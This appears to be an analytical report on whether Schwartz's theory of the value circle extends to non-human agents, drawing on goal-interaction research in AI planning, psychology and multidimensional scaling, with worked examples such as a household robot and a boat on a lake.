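# Compatible and conflicting goals: does the logic behind the human value circle hold for any agent?

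## The value circle and the claim about where it comes from

The theory of basic human values describes what people consider important in life and how those things relate to one another. Shalom H. Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, has developed it since the late 1980s. The theory lists ten broad values, among them security, achievement and benevolence, which Schwartz thinks people in every culture recognise. It arranges them in a circle, in which neighbouring values are compatible and values on opposite sides conflict.

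Schwartz also explains why values form a circle. People act on their values, and an act that serves one value often helps or obstructs another. This short version of the explanation includes nothing about bodies, feelings or societies. It seems to fit any agent (anything that chooses actions to reach goals) that has several goals and too little time, money or attention for all of them, whether the agent is a person, a firm or a computer program. Any such agent might therefore show the same pattern. Or the short version may leave out essential parts of the explanation, and the circle may be specific to humans. Much depends on exactly what Schwartz claimed, and he made several claims at once.

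### Ten values from three requirements

Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in the life of a person "or other social entity". Security and independence meet this definition, but thirst and a preference for blue ties don't. In *Basic Human Values*, he also describes values as beliefs tied inextricably to emotion. Taken strictly, that would rule out values in an agent without emotions by definition. The 1994 definition is therefore more useful here, and for agents other than people, the word "goal" assumes less than "value".

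Schwartz derived the ten values from three requirements that, in his view, every individual and every society has to meet, rather than by sorting questionnaire answers. The requirements are individuals' biological needs, the needs of coordinated social interaction, and what groups need in order to run smoothly and survive. People turn these necessities into conscious goals and name them so that they can talk about them with others. Conformity, for instance, comes from the requirements of interaction and group survival, because both depend on individuals holding back impulses that might hurt others. Self-direction comes from a biological need for mastery and from the need for autonomy in social interaction.

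The table lists the ten values in their order around the circle. For each value, it gives the requirements from which Schwartz derived it and the emphasis he thinks it shares with the next value. Because the values form a circle, the last one is paired with the first.

| Value | Central goal | Requirements behind it | Emphasis shared with the next value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Status and prestige, control over people and resources | Interaction, group | Social superiority and esteem |
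| Achievement | Personal success through competence, by social standards | Interaction, group | Self-centred satisfaction |
| Hedonism | Pleasure and sensuous gratification for oneself | Organism | Desire for pleasant arousal |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Organism | Interest in novelty and mastery |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Organism, interaction | Reliance on one's own judgement, comfort with diversity |
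| Universalism | Understanding, tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Organism, group | Concern for others beyond selfish interests |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people with whom one is often in contact | Organism, interaction, group | Normative behaviour that promotes close relationships |
| Conformity | Restraint of acts and impulses likely to upset others or violate norms | Interaction, group | Subordination of self to social expectations |
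| Tradition | Respect for the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion | Group | Preservation of arrangements that give life certainty |
| Security | Safety, harmony and stability of society, relationships and self | Organism, interaction, group | Control of relationships and resources against uncertainty |

In the third column, hedonism and stimulation are based only on bodily needs, while power, achievement, conformity and tradition are not based on them at all. Schwartz thinks universalism emerges once people meet outsiders, see that groups depend on each other and notice that natural resources are scarce. By this derivation, an agent with no body that works among other agents would have grounds for some of the ten values but not for others.

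Schwartz regards the ten values as parts of one continuum of motives, and he drew the borders between them for convenience, so the exact number is not very important. Schwartz and Bilsky (1987), in *Toward A Universal Psychological Structure of Human Values*, began with eight domains, and a later refined version of the theory has nineteen. The circle has one irregularity. Tradition and conformity share a wedge, with tradition on the outside, because both involve subordinating oneself to expectations set by others. Schwartz had not foreseen this, and he changed the theory after early data contradicted his first version of the structure.

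Two oppositions summarize the circle. Openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) involves thinking and acting for oneself and welcoming change. It is opposed to conservation (security, conformity and tradition), which involves self-restriction and keeping things as they are. Self-enhancement (power and achievement), which involves pursuing one's own relative success, is opposed to self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence), which involves concern for the welfare of other people. Hedonism belongs partly to openness to change and partly to self-enhancement.

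### How ratings become a map

The evidence for the circle comes mainly from questionnaires analysed by multidimensional scaling, a method that maps items as points, with closely related items near each other. In Schwartz's survey, respondents rate 56 specific values, such as "wealth" or "an exciting life", as guiding principles in their own lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). The researcher then computes a correlation across respondents for each of the 1,540 pairs of items. The correlation is high if people who rate one item highly tend to rate the other highly too, and negative if they tend to rate it low. A program arranges the 56 points on a flat surface so that, as far as possible, pairs with higher correlations lie closer together. Schwartz used a variant, smallest space analysis, in which only the rank order of the distances matters. The last step took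 trained judgement. He drew boundaries around clusters of points and accepted a region as "power", for example, if at least 70 per cent of its items were ones he had linked to power beforehand. He then looked for lines from a common centre that divided the map into wedges. The two oppositions appeared in nearly all of his 97 samples from 44 countries.

Such a map is based on how important people say things are, not on what they do. The correlations are calculated across a group of respondents, because one person who fills in the questionnaire once provides 56 ratings but no correlations. Drawing the same kind of map for another kind of agent therefore requires many sets of ratings and a decision about what counts as a separate respondent.

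### The assumption about action

Schwartz explains the shape of the map of ratings by adding an assumption, which he openly describes as one. He writes that actions in pursuit of any value have psychological, practical and social consequences that may conflict with the pursuit of other values or be compatible with it.

In his examples, achievement conflicts with benevolence because seeking success for oneself is likely to obstruct actions that would help others who need it. Tradition conflicts with stimulation because accepting customs handed down from the past is likely to inhibit the search for novelty and excitement. Benevolence and conformity are compatible because both lead people to behave in ways their close group approves of. In *Basic Human Values* he adds that achievement and power strengthen each other, since personal success tends to raise a person's social position and authority,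 which in turn help with further success.

The distinction between practical, social and psychological consequences matters a great deal for agents other than people. A lawyer who works as hard as she can for a partnership spends evenings at the office that she could have spent with a sick friend, which is a practical consequence. Her other friends may come to think she is cold, which is a social consequence, and a habit of measuring herself against rivals may conflict with sympathy, which is a psychological one. Only the loss of time would apply unchanged to an agent with no friends and no moods.

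Conflict in this sense applies to acts, so a person can still hold both values. Schwartz, in *Understanding values*, says that people can and do pursue competing values, though "not in a single act" but through different acts, at different times and in different settings. Later descriptions of the theory vary in how strictly they take this. *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China* says that two values conflict if actions that promote one do so at the expense of the other. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* is stricter, stating that an act cannot promote opposing values at the same time. That is surely too strong, since a father who wins a promotion that pays for his daughter's treatment has served both achievement and benevolence. The 1994 wording, "may conflict" and "likely to obstruct", describes a tendency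 and so allows for cases like this.

Schwartz also gives a second, different explanation in the 1994 paper. He says that "at a more basic level", values form a continuum of related motivations, and this continuum gives rise to the circle. Power lies next to achievement, for example, because both are about superiority and esteem, as the last column of the table describes. In this explanation, values are close because their motives are similar, not because of the consequences of acting on them. He likewise says that "an exciting life" and "a varied life" lie close together on the scaling maps because they mean similar things.

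Goals with similar motives are often compatible in action, since the same acts tend to serve similar ends. But different motives can also lead to the same acts. Schwartz notes in *Basic Human Values* that benevolence and conformity both promote cooperation, benevolence out of inner concern and conformity to avoid trouble for oneself. Goals with the same motive can also conflict. A student who wants to excel at both the violin and chess has two goals of the same kind, but time spent practicing one is not available for the other.

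If the value circle comes from the consequences of action, something like it might appear in any agent that acts under limits. If it comes from similarities among particular human motives, there is no reason to expect it in an agent with other motives. In his own summaries, Schwartz leans towards consequences. In 1987, Schwartz and Bilsky postulated that the structure reflects how far it is feasible, "motivationally and practically", to give two values high priority together. *Basic Human Values* attributes the structure to the conflicts people experience when they act on their values. But the word "motivationally" in the 1987 version means that similarity of motive could still be part of the explanation.

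### Whose interests, and how much anxiety

In later statements Schwartz adds two principles that also order the circle. *Understanding values* gives them in a compact form.

One way values differ is in whose interests they serve. Power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction mainly regulate how people express their own interests and characteristics. Benevolence, universalism, tradition, conformity and security mainly regulate how people relate to others and affect others' interests. Universalism and security lie on the border because their goals also concern a person's own interests.

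The other principle concerns anxiety. Conformity, tradition, security and power help people cope with an uncertain world by avoiding conflict, keeping the current order or controlling threats. Schwartz calls these values self-protective. He calls hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism and benevolence growth values, because they express motives free of anxiety. Achievement belongs to both groups, because meeting social standards can calm anxiety and also confirm a person's sense of competence.

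Each principle divides the circle in half along a different line. Together they produce the same four groups as the two oppositions, provided achievement counts as self-protective. Personal and growth-oriented values make up openness to change (including hedonism), personal and self-protective ones self-enhancement, social and growth-oriented ones self-transcendence, and social and self-protective ones conservation. The main layout of the circle can therefore be derived from two questions about motives, without asking whether any act obstructs another. One of those questions is about anxiety. An agent without anxiety might still have something that plays the same role, such as a goal of guarding against loss, but this would have to be shown for that particular agent.

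### Five claims in one

The statement "Values form a circle because some conflict and others are compatible" contains at least five claims, and the evidence for each is different.

1. Any agent with several goals and limited means finds some of those goals compatible and others in conflict.
2. These relations are stable: the same goals help or hinder each other from one situation to the next.
3. The relations form a circle.
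4. The agent's priorities come to mirror the relations, so that giving one goal high priority goes with giving compatible goals high priority and conflicting goals low priority.
5. The two main oppositions have the human content, namely openness to change against conservation and self-enhancement against self-transcendence.

Someone can accept claim 1 without accepting the other four. It is the most general of the five and the easiest to believe, but even it is not true by definition. For example, when a program divides one fixed budget among unrelated tasks, every pair of its goals conflicts and no pair is compatible.

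Claim 2 is about the structure of values, which is separate from their importance. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, a paper on comparing value surveys between countries, defines a value hierarchy as the relative importance of values to an individual, and places Schwartz's central claim in the structure, meaning which values go with which. People can rank the ten values quite differently and still share the structure. But circumstances change how easily someone can pursue a value. Schwartz points out that wealthy people can pursue power more easily than others, and that parents of dependent children have to give up risky activities. Such differences may average out among people, who mostly live under roughly similar constraints. It is harder to be confident that they would for a delivery robot, whose goals of speed and caution conflict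 on a crowded pavement but hardly at all on an empty one.

The circle in claim 3 requires more than stable relations between values. Moving around the circle from any value, in either direction, conflict with that value must gradually increase and then decrease on the way back. Two opposed groups of values with nothing in between would be stable and satisfy claims 1 and 2, but they would not form a circle.

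Claim 4 is the easiest to miss, but the theory's use of survey evidence depends on it. The surveys measure priorities, so they are evidence about the relations between goals in action only if priorities follow those relations. Schwartz proposes a mechanism by which this happens in people. He reports that they typically upgrade values they can readily attain and downgrade values their circumstances keep them from pursuing. For example, people in jobs with freedom of choice come to care more about self-direction and less about conformity. Two of the ten values, power and security, are exceptions. They become more important when something blocks them, so people who go through economic hardship and upheaval care more about both. Even in people, then, priorities do not simply adapt to what is feasible. In an agent whose designer has fixed the weights of its goals, they need not adapt at all, however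 often goals such as speed and caution conflict.

The content in claim 5 comes from the three requirements, and so from organisms that live in groups. Limited means alone do not lead to tradition as a value. The content also varies in strength across human societies. *Relations Among Higher Order Values Around the World*, a meta-analysis, found that the contrast between social and personal focus dominates in most countries, while the contrast between growth and self-protection is pronounced only in the more economically developed ones.

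Recent work on artificial agents shows how easily people conflate the five claims. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) describes tests of large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, using twelve pairs of conflicting values from Schwartz's circle. Each pair spans one of the circle's two oppositions and is described as "a genuine motivational trade-off". The paper justifies using the theory on the grounds that researchers have validated it in 82 countries, which is supposed to make it applicable to models that learned from text of many cultures, and that earlier work found language models able to represent its dimensions. This is a sensible way to write dilemmas that human readers will recognise, but surveys of people, in however many countries, support claims 3 and 5 only for people. A model that can represent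 the dimensions has learned how people arrange their values, and it could have learned that without facing any of the trade-offs itself. For example, writing a paragraph in favour of power does not use up time that the model needed for acting on universalism.

*Agent-ValueBench* (2026), a set of tests for the values of AI agents, borrows the same structure of neighbouring and opposing values from human psychology. Its method assumes much less, though, and would work without the circle. When a situation forces an agent to choose between legitimate but mutually exclusive goals, the choice reveals the agent's priorities. This requires only a real conflict in the situation and priorities that persist from one task to the next.

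## Identify why two goals help or hinder each other

Some goals conflict only because the agent lacks the time or energy for both. Others conflict because an action for one spoils something the other needs, or because the two goals contradict each other. An agent that works faster or in several places at once may not be short of time, but contradictory goals would conflict in any agent. Goals also help each other for different reasons, some of which depend on circumstances. So it makes sense to find out why each pair of goals helps or hinders each other before asking whether an agent's goals form anything like Schwartz's circle.

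### Five questions to ask about a pair

Facilitation means that pursuing one goal advances another, and interference means that it sets the other back. Competition means that two goals draw on the same limited resources, so using them for one leaves less for the other, though neither goal directly harms the other. Five questions are enough to tell which of these relations apply to a pair of goals.

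1. Can both end states hold at once? A heating controller that must keep the same bedroom at 18 degrees and at 22 degrees will fail, however much fuel it has. This is interference that no choice of actions can remove.
2. Do the goals need the same limited resource, and more of it than the agent has? Two deliveries that both need a firm's only van at nine o'clock compete for the van. A second van ends the competition.
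3. Does an action for one goal undo a condition the other needs? A cook who opens the window to clear the smoke lets out the warmth in which the dough is rising. This is interference too, but it comes from the action, and an extractor fan would avoid it.
4. Can one action serve both goals? Cycling to work saves the fare and provides exercise, so the two goals facilitate each other.
5. Does reaching one goal supply means for the other? Someone who passes a driving test can then take a job that requires a licence. This is facilitation, and it may run in one direction only, since the job does nothing for the test.

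Two goals may help each other in one respect and hinder each other in another, so it's a mistake to stop at the first question that reveals a relation. The questions of whether pursuing one goal undoes conditions the other needs, and whether it supplies means to the other, need to be asked in both directions. If both end states can hold together and the answer to every other question is no, the goals are unrelated.

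Competition and interference are the hardest to tell apart. A simple check is to imagine that the agent has as much of the scarce resource as it could use. If the conflict disappears, the goals were only competing. The open window would still chill the dough if the cook had unlimited time, so that is interference.

Whether two goals help or hinder each other also depends on their wording. "Clean the floor once a day" leaves an agent much more freedom than "keep the floor clean at all times", so a goal that conflicts with the stricter wording may not conflict with the looser one.

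### How planning research arrived at the same distinctions

Computer scientists needed distinctions like these to build programs that could plan, and they worked them out without any theory of human values. Robert Wilensky, at Berkeley, thought that planning for a single everyday goal was fairly simple and that most of the difficulty came from interactions between goals. *A Model for Planning in Everyday Situations* (Wilensky, 1981) gives the example of someone who needs nails and a hammer. The plan for each is to go to the hardware store, buy the item and come home. Carrying out the two plans separately would be silly, but a program that handles one goal at a time cannot detect this. PANDORA, the planning program his group was building, compared the two plans, found shared preconditions and combined the plans into one trip.

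When goals conflict, Wilensky's planner first looks for the cause. If the plans cause the conflict, it looks for other plans. In one of Wilensky's stories, John wants his newspaper, but it is raining and he can't find his raincoat, so he sends the dog. In another version, he listens to the news on the radio instead. If the conflict comes from some other circumstance, the planner can try to change it. For example, John is ill on the morning of a meeting with his boss and asks to postpone it. Wilensky thought this second method could work even when the goals exclude each other as things stand. John wants to live in San Francisco and near Mary, who lives in New York, so he tries to persuade her to move. If nothing works, the planner estimates what each goal is worth and gives up the less valuable one, or settles for part of it. For example, John can run through the rain to get less wet.

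Wilensky's scheme follows four general principles: avoid wasting resources, achieve as many goals as possible, maximise the value of the goals achieved, and avoid impossible goals. None of them is about security, power or any other particular human value. Most of his examples are about people, because he wanted the same knowledge to help a program understand stories. But he treats a planner that notices its power supply is low the same way as one that notices it is hungry. His book *Planning and Understanding* (1983) extends the scheme to relations between the goals of different planners.

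Two decades later, *Detecting & Avoiding Interference Between Goals in Intelligent Agents* (Thangarajah, Padgham and Winikoff, 2003) presented a way for software agents to find such relations while pursuing several goals at once. These agents choose from a library of ready-made plans. Each goal has one or more plans that would achieve it, and a plan may contain subgoals with plans of their own, so the goals and plans form a tree. To achieve a goal, the agent needs to carry out only one of its plans, but it must achieve every subgoal in that plan.

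The agent works up the tree from the bottom and summarises what each goal involves. It separates what the goal will definitely require, because every available plan requires it, from what the goal may require, because only some plans do. Suppose a Mars rover has 100 units of energy and must collect a soil sample at one site and a rock sample at another. It can reach the soil by a route that uses 40 units or one that uses 70, and the rock by a route that uses 30 or one that uses 50. The two goals together need between 70 and 120 units, so the rover can achieve both unless it takes the more demanding route to each. With 60 units it would have to give up one goal, and with 130 it could achieve both by any of these routes. The agent can therefore use the summaries to work out whether competition is certain, impossible or dependent on its own choices.

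Conditions need different treatment because the order of events matters. Suppose the rover has driven to the soil site but has not yet taken the sample. Its next step now depends on the condition that it is at the site. An agent that takes turns between its goals might then drive off to the rock, and in the worst case it would shuttle between the sites until the battery ran out and collect nothing. Thangarajah and colleagues prevent this by having the agent record that it must stay at the soil site until it has the sample. Before the agent starts a step for another goal, it compares the step's likely effects with the recorded conditions. If the step would undo one of them, it has to wait. If only some of the available plans for the step would undo the condition, the agent may be able to use another plan.

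The agents can look for facilitation in much the same way, as a companion paper from the same year describes. If plans for two goals would produce the same effect, the agent can produce it once for both. A rover that needs soil and rock from the same place can collect both in one trip, which also saves energy for other goals. Later work applies the idea to robots in buildings. *Partial Order Temporal Plan Merging for Mobile Robot Tasks*, by Mudrova, Lacerda and Hawes, describes a method that merges the plans for a service robot's independent tasks and takes advantage of locations the tasks share.

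All this supports the claim that an agent needs no human body or human feelings for its goals to help and hinder each other, but it doesn't show that every agent's goals do both. An agent may also have no information about how its goals affect each other. In Thangarajah and colleagues' system, programmers have to specify what each plan needs and does. It is also hard in general to work out whether an agent can achieve all its goals before its resources run out. Shaw, Farwer and Bordini (2008), in *Theoretical and Experimental Results on the Goal-Plan Tree Problem*, class this problem as NP-complete, which means that no known method stays fast in every case as the number of goals and plans grows. Many agents don't try to work it out. Winikoff, in *A Formal Framework for Reasoning about Goal Interactions*, calls common agent platforms "surprisingly naive" about interactions between goals. A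 rover that runs on such a platform would still drain its battery between the two sites, but its priorities wouldn't reflect the conflict, so Schwartz's explanation of the survey evidence wouldn't apply to it.

### Personal goals: one dimension or two

Psychologists who study personal goals use a very similar scheme. *On Means and Ends (2015)* cites Arie Kruglanski for the view that goals are mental representations linking means and ends. In the goal systems theory he developed with colleagues, a means that serves several goals is called "multifinal". The single trip to the hardware store is a multifinal means, and asking whether one action can serve both goals is a way to look for one.

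The two fields did not arrive at their similar ideas independently. Michaela Riediger and Alexandra Freund, who did much of the psychological work on relations between goals, cited Wilensky's book when they described the forms facilitation takes. Psychology adds measurement, so researchers can check whether facilitation and interference are two ends of one scale, as the words "compatible" and "conflicting" suggest, or two separate things.

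Riediger and Freund (2004), in *Interference and Facilitation Among Personal Goals*, asked 111 adults in Berlin to name four goals that were important to them. About half the participants were in their twenties, and the rest were aged about 60 to 78. They then rated how each goal affected each of the other three, answering six items for each of the twelve combinations. Three items asked how often pursuing goal A leaves less time, energy or money for goal B than the person would like. One asked how often the person does something for A that is incompatible with B. The other two measured facilitation by asking whether pursuing A sets the stage for B and how often something done for A also benefits B.

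People's scores for facilitation and interference were largely unrelated, whereas opposites would have a strong negative correlation. The correlation was 0.19 in the first study and −0.01 in a second study of 145 people who had just begun to exercise. It was 0.16 among 81 of those people who later kept diaries for a third study, though this isn't really a separate result, because it uses the questionnaire they had already filled in. Factor analysis, which looks for the few underlying dimensions that could account for many ratings, produced one dimension for facilitation and another for interference. In the second study, a model that assumed no correlation between the two still fitted the data well.

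Facilitation and interference also correlated with different things. People who reported more interference were less satisfied and had more negative feelings, but they didn't put less effort into their goals. People who reported more facilitation put in more effort, but on most measures they were no happier. For the exercise study, Riediger and Freund obtained attendance records from the sports facilities. In the fourth and fifth months, participants came more often if they had said at the start that exercise and their other goals helped each other. Facilitation didn't predict attendance in the first three months, and interference didn't predict it in any month. The effects are small, but this pattern would be hard to explain if facilitation and interference were opposite ends of a single scale.

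Response habits may hide some opposition between the two, since people who tick high numbers on every item push the correlation upwards. The correlations also compare people with one another, whereas a circle depends on differences between pairs of goals. But Riediger and Freund also analysed each of the twelve ratings separately and found the same two dimensions every time. Because participants had chosen their own goals, each of those analyses covered many different pairs. Personal goals such as "exercise regularly" are narrower than Schwartz's values, so the study doesn't test his circle directly, but it does cover the kind of consequence of action that he uses to explain the circle.

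Two goals can both help and hinder each other, which a single distance on a circle can't show. Riediger and Freund describe a person who wants to succeed at work and to exercise regularly. Exercise relieves stress, which helps with work, but it also takes up time that the person could have spent working. Earlier studies had used a single scale from "very harmful" to "very helpful", on which this person might well choose the midpoint, as might someone whose two goals are unrelated. A map of net compatibility has the same problem. Suppose work and exercise score 4 out of 5 for both facilitation and interference, while learning Italian and mending the fence score 1 for both. Subtracting interference from facilitation gives zero for each pair, so the map shows the same distance between the goals in both pairs. Yet the first person has a lot to gain from a better plan, such as cycling to the office,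 while the second has almost nothing to gain.

Distance is also the same in both directions, but one goal may help another without being helped in return. Geometric measures of compatibility therefore first need a rule for combining several numbers into one, and the shape they produce depends partly on that rule.

### A household robot with four goals

A household robot has one battery, a loud vacuum cleaner and rubber wheels that make almost no noise, and it has to park at a dock to charge. Its owner wants it to vacuum the floors once a day, stay charged, keep quiet at night and fetch things when someone asks. All four end states can hold together, so none of the six pairs of goals is contradictory, and each pair's label depends on the answers to the other four questions.

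The table also shows what happens if the owner buys a second battery or a second robot. The second battery charges at the dock while the robot runs on the first, and swapping them takes a minute. The second robot is identical to the first, with its own battery and dock, and one program directs both robots.

| Pair of goals | One robot, one battery | With a second battery | With a second robot |
|---|---|---|---|
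| Clean and stay charged | Facilitation: charging supplies power for vacuuming. Interference: vacuuming drains the battery. Competition: the robot can't vacuum at the dock | Competition almost gone. Vacuuming still drains a battery, but a swap fixes this quickly | Competition gone: one robot vacuums while the other charges. The rest stays |
| Clean and keep quiet | Interference at night, no relation by day | No change | No change |
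| Clean and fetch | Competition for the robot's time and for power. Some facilitation: returning a toy to its owner also clears the floor | Competition for power mostly gone, competition for time stays | Competition gone, facilitation stays |
| Stay charged and keep quiet | Facilitation: a night at the dock serves both | Facilitation gone: the spare battery charges whatever the robot is doing | Facilitation weaker: charging keeps only one of the robots still |
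| Stay charged and fetch | As for cleaning, but with a smaller drain on the battery | Competition almost gone | Competition gone |
| Keep quiet and fetch | Unrelated | No change | No change |

Cleaning and staying charged are related in almost every way two goals can be, while keeping quiet and fetching are not related in any of them. A single score would make these two pairs look alike if the help and harm between cleaning and charging happened to balance.

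The second battery removes some of the help between the robot's goals as well as some of the hindrance. Charging used to keep the robot parked all night, which also kept it quiet. Now that a battery can charge on its own, charging no longer keeps the robot quiet. An agent with more means may therefore have fewer goals that help each other as well as fewer that conflict.

Of the five related pairs of goals, only cleaning and quiet would keep the same relation if we added a second battery or a second robot. The robot can avoid the conflict by vacuuming during the day, which is Wilensky's method of finding another plan, or the owner can change the circumstances by buying a quieter vacuum cleaner. If the owner insists on spotless floors at all hours, the two goals will conflict whenever someone drops crumbs at night.

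People often mistake competition for time for a conflict between the goals themselves. Suppose the owner looks through a month of the single robot's records and finds that it vacuumed least on the days when it ran the most errands. Errands left less time for vacuuming, but they didn't make the floor dirtier. With two robots, the pattern would disappear. A shortage of time alone makes every goal compete with every other, so it can't determine which goals are neighbours on a circle and which are opposites.

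Studies of people can lead to the same mistake. Three of the four interference items in Riediger and Freund's questionnaire are about shortages of time, energy or money, so they measure competition. People who reported a shortage of time also tended to report incompatible actions (correlation 0.68), so combining the items is reasonable for describing people. But we can't tell from the combined score which conflicts would remain for an agent with more time. Schwartz's opposition between achievement and benevolence needs the same check. For the lawyer who works late instead of visiting a sick friend, the two values only compete for time. If becoming a partner also required her to do things that hurt her friends, the conflict would remain even if she had more time.

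## Work out whether the relations form a circle

Ten goals make 45 pairs, and whether the goals form a circle depends on how all 45 relations fit together. Many of an agent's goals can help each other, and many can conflict, without the relations forming a circle. A simple model makes it easy to check for a circle because it lets us calculate the relations. The model is new to this report and isn't part of Schwartz's theory. All calculations below that aren't credited to an author are also new.

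### Goals as directions of effort

Suppose a farmer can put effort into weeding, draining her land and digging ponds, and she wants a large wheat harvest. Each unit of weeding advances this goal by 0.8, each unit of draining advances it by 0.6, and ponds have no effect. The goal's effect vector, which lists how much each action advances or harms the goal, is (0.8, 0.6, 0). She also wants plenty of frogs. Each unit of pond digging advances that goal by 0.8, weeding has no effect, and each unit of draining sets it back by 0.6, so its effect vector is (0, −0.6, 0.8). She can also block the drains, which counts as negative draining and so helps the frogs but harms the wheat.

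Both vectors have length 1, because the squares of their entries add up to 1. The farmer's effort is also a vector, and its length can be at most 1 because her means are limited. We find her progress on a goal by multiplying each entry of her effort by the matching entry of the goal's effect vector and adding up the results. Her progress on any one goal can be at most 1, which she reaches by dividing her effort in the same proportions as the goal's effect vector.

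The angle between two effect vectors measures how compatible the goals are. Its cosine is the progress the agent makes on one goal while doing what is best for the other. The cosine is 1 if the same actions are best for both goals (0°), 0 if the goals are unrelated (90°) and −1 if every step towards one is an equal step back from the other (180°). For wheat and frogs it is −0.36 (about 111°), so if the farmer works only for the wheat, the frogs lose 0.36 for every 1 the wheat gains.

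Suppose an agent wants to make equal progress on two goals, and as much as possible. If the angle between the goals' effect vectors is θ, its total progress on the two goals can't exceed the length of the vectors' sum, which is 2cos(θ/2). So each goal gets at most cos(θ/2) of its maximum, which the agent achieves by acting in the direction halfway between the vectors. That is 0.87 at 60°, 0.71 at 90°, 0.50 at 120° and 0 at 180°. The farmer gets 0.57 for both wheat and frogs by putting equal effort into weeding and ponds and leaving the drains alone.

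Even two unrelated goals each lose 29 per cent of their maximum in this compromise, only because they compete for effort and not because either harms the other. Ten unrelated goals would each get 0.32 of their maximum. A loss alone therefore does not show that two goals interfere with each other. In this model, two goals interfere only if the even compromise gives each less than 0.71 of its maximum.

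The exact figure depends on how effort adds up. Limiting the length of the effort vector limits the sum of squares, so each extra unit of the same kind of effort uses up more of the limit than the last. This suits an agent that tires or faces diminishing returns. If the agent instead had a fixed number of hours to divide, two unrelated goals would each get half their maximum.

A cosine, like a distance on a circle, is a single number that is the same in both directions, so it can't represent one-way help or a pair of goals that both help and hinder each other.

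### Four agents and their maps

The map of an agent's goals depends on both the agent and the numbers used to draw it, so the same agent can produce different shapes. These numbers could be the cosines between effect vectors, the correlations between the amounts of effort that goals receive over many days, or the correlations between importance ratings across many respondents. Schwartz used the ratings.

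Suppose a program divides a fixed amount of computing time among ten tasks every day. The tasks are interchangeable, so each task's share has the same variance v and each pair of shares has the same covariance c. The matrix to map contains the correlations between the shares over many days. Because the shares always add up to the same total, the variance of the total is zero. That variance is also the sum of the ten variances and 90 covariances, since each of the 45 pairs counts twice. So 10v + 90c = 0, which gives c = −v/9. Every correlation is therefore −1/9, or about −0.11. For n tasks, it is −1/(n−1).

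Each of the ten tasks conflicts slightly, and equally, with every other. Three points can be equally far apart on a flat surface and four in ordinary space, but ten need nine dimensions. The variance is the same in each of the nine, so a flat map shows only 2/9 of it, or 22 per cent. With three tasks, the correlation would be −0.5 and the points would form an equilateral triangle, whose corners always lie on a circle. A circle among three goals is therefore not evidence of anything beyond a fixed budget.

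The cosines between the effect vectors of the ten tasks are all 0, because each task benefits only from its own computing time. But if the program has to use its whole budget every day, it can only move time between tasks, and the cosines for such moves are again −0.11.

A researcher who maps the ten tasks on a flat surface may still see a ring. When all the dissimilarities are equal, a standard form of multidimensional scaling places the points in concentric circles on a flat map. Andreas Buja and colleagues proved this in 1994, as Groenen and Borg (2013) report in *The Past, Present, and Future of Multidimensional Scaling*. In *Artefactual Structure from Least Squares Multidimensional Scaling*, Hughes and Lowe drew 1,000 random points from cubes with 5, 10, 30 and 100 dimensions and made flat maps of them using two measures of error. The measure based on squared distances produced a ring,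 which was already clear at ten dimensions, but the measure based on ordinary distances did not. A widely used routine in the statistics package SPSS relies on squared distances.

The order of the goals around the ring is a better test than the ring itself. If all the correlations are equal, any two goals can swap places without making the map fit worse, so the order should change from one set of data to the next.

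A heating controller in an office with one thermostat serves ten people who each want a different temperature, from 16 to 25 degrees. It has ten goals but only one trade-off. If we map the differences between the preferred temperatures, the goals lie on a line from 16 to 25. Goals further apart conflict more, so 16 and 25 conflict most and the line doesn't close into a circle. If we map the cosines instead, the result depends only on whether each goal requires more heat or less. With the room at 20.5 degrees, five goals require more and five require less, so every cosine is either 1 or −1 and the ten goals fall on just two points.

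A line can also look like part of a circle. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, studied how 401 members of the US House of Representatives voted on 669 occasions in 2005. Their model places the members in order on a line from left to right. Classical scaling recovers the line if all the distances between members are known exactly, but often only the distances between similar members are reliable. Diaconis and colleagues therefore used a measure that levels off as members get further apart, which bent the line into a horseshoe. The real votes produced two horseshoes, one for each party.

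The goals at the two ends of a horseshoe should be among the most strongly conflicting pairs, whereas neighbouring goals on a circle are always compatible. Checking nine of the ten neighbouring pairs of Schwartz's values is therefore not enough to show that they form a circle, because the tenth pair could be the two ends of a horseshoe.

Some resources are useful for almost every goal. Suppose an agent can earn money and spend it on any of its goals, and that earning accounts for a share g of each effect vector's squared length. The matrix to map contains the cosines between effect vectors. A cosine that was c without the money becomes g + (1−g)c, which is higher for every pair that wasn't already perfectly compatible. If g is one half, a cosine of −0.11 becomes 0.44. Two completely opposed goals go from −1 to 0, so they look unrelated, but they still conflict when the agent has to decide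 what to do with the money.

The last agent is a boat in the middle of a large round lake, with ten landing stages evenly spaced around the shore. It has ten goals, each to get closer to one of the stages. The matrix again contains the cosines between effect vectors, which here are the directions of the landing stages. Neighbouring stages are 36° apart, so a goal has a cosine of 0.81 with its neighbours, 0.31 with the goals two steps away, −0.31 with those three steps away, −0.81 with those four steps away, and −1 with the goal directly across the lake. An even compromise between neighbours achieves 0.95 of the maximum for each, while an even compromise between opposites achieves nothing for either. Two dimensions contain all the variance, and the map is a perfect circle.

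| Agent | Matrix mapped | Entries | Where the goals lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program with ten interchangeable tasks and a fixed budget | Correlations between the tasks' shares over many days | All −0.11 | Equally far apart in nine dimensions |
| Heating controller with ten preferred temperatures | Differences between the temperatures | 1 to 9 degrees | On a line |
| Any agent with a resource that is useful for all its goals | Cosines between effect vectors | All higher than without the resource, unless already 1 | In the same arrangement as before, but with more positive relations |
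| Boat with ten landing stages around it | Cosines between effect vectors | 0.81, 0.31, −0.31, −0.81 and −1 | On a circle |

The boat shows that goals can form a circle without human feelings or a society. Its goals form a circle because the surface of the lake is flat and there are landing stages on every side. Limited fuel doesn't explain the circle, since the program also has limited means and its goals don't form one. If a submarine also had goals above and below it, its goals would form a sphere.

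### Guttman's circumplex

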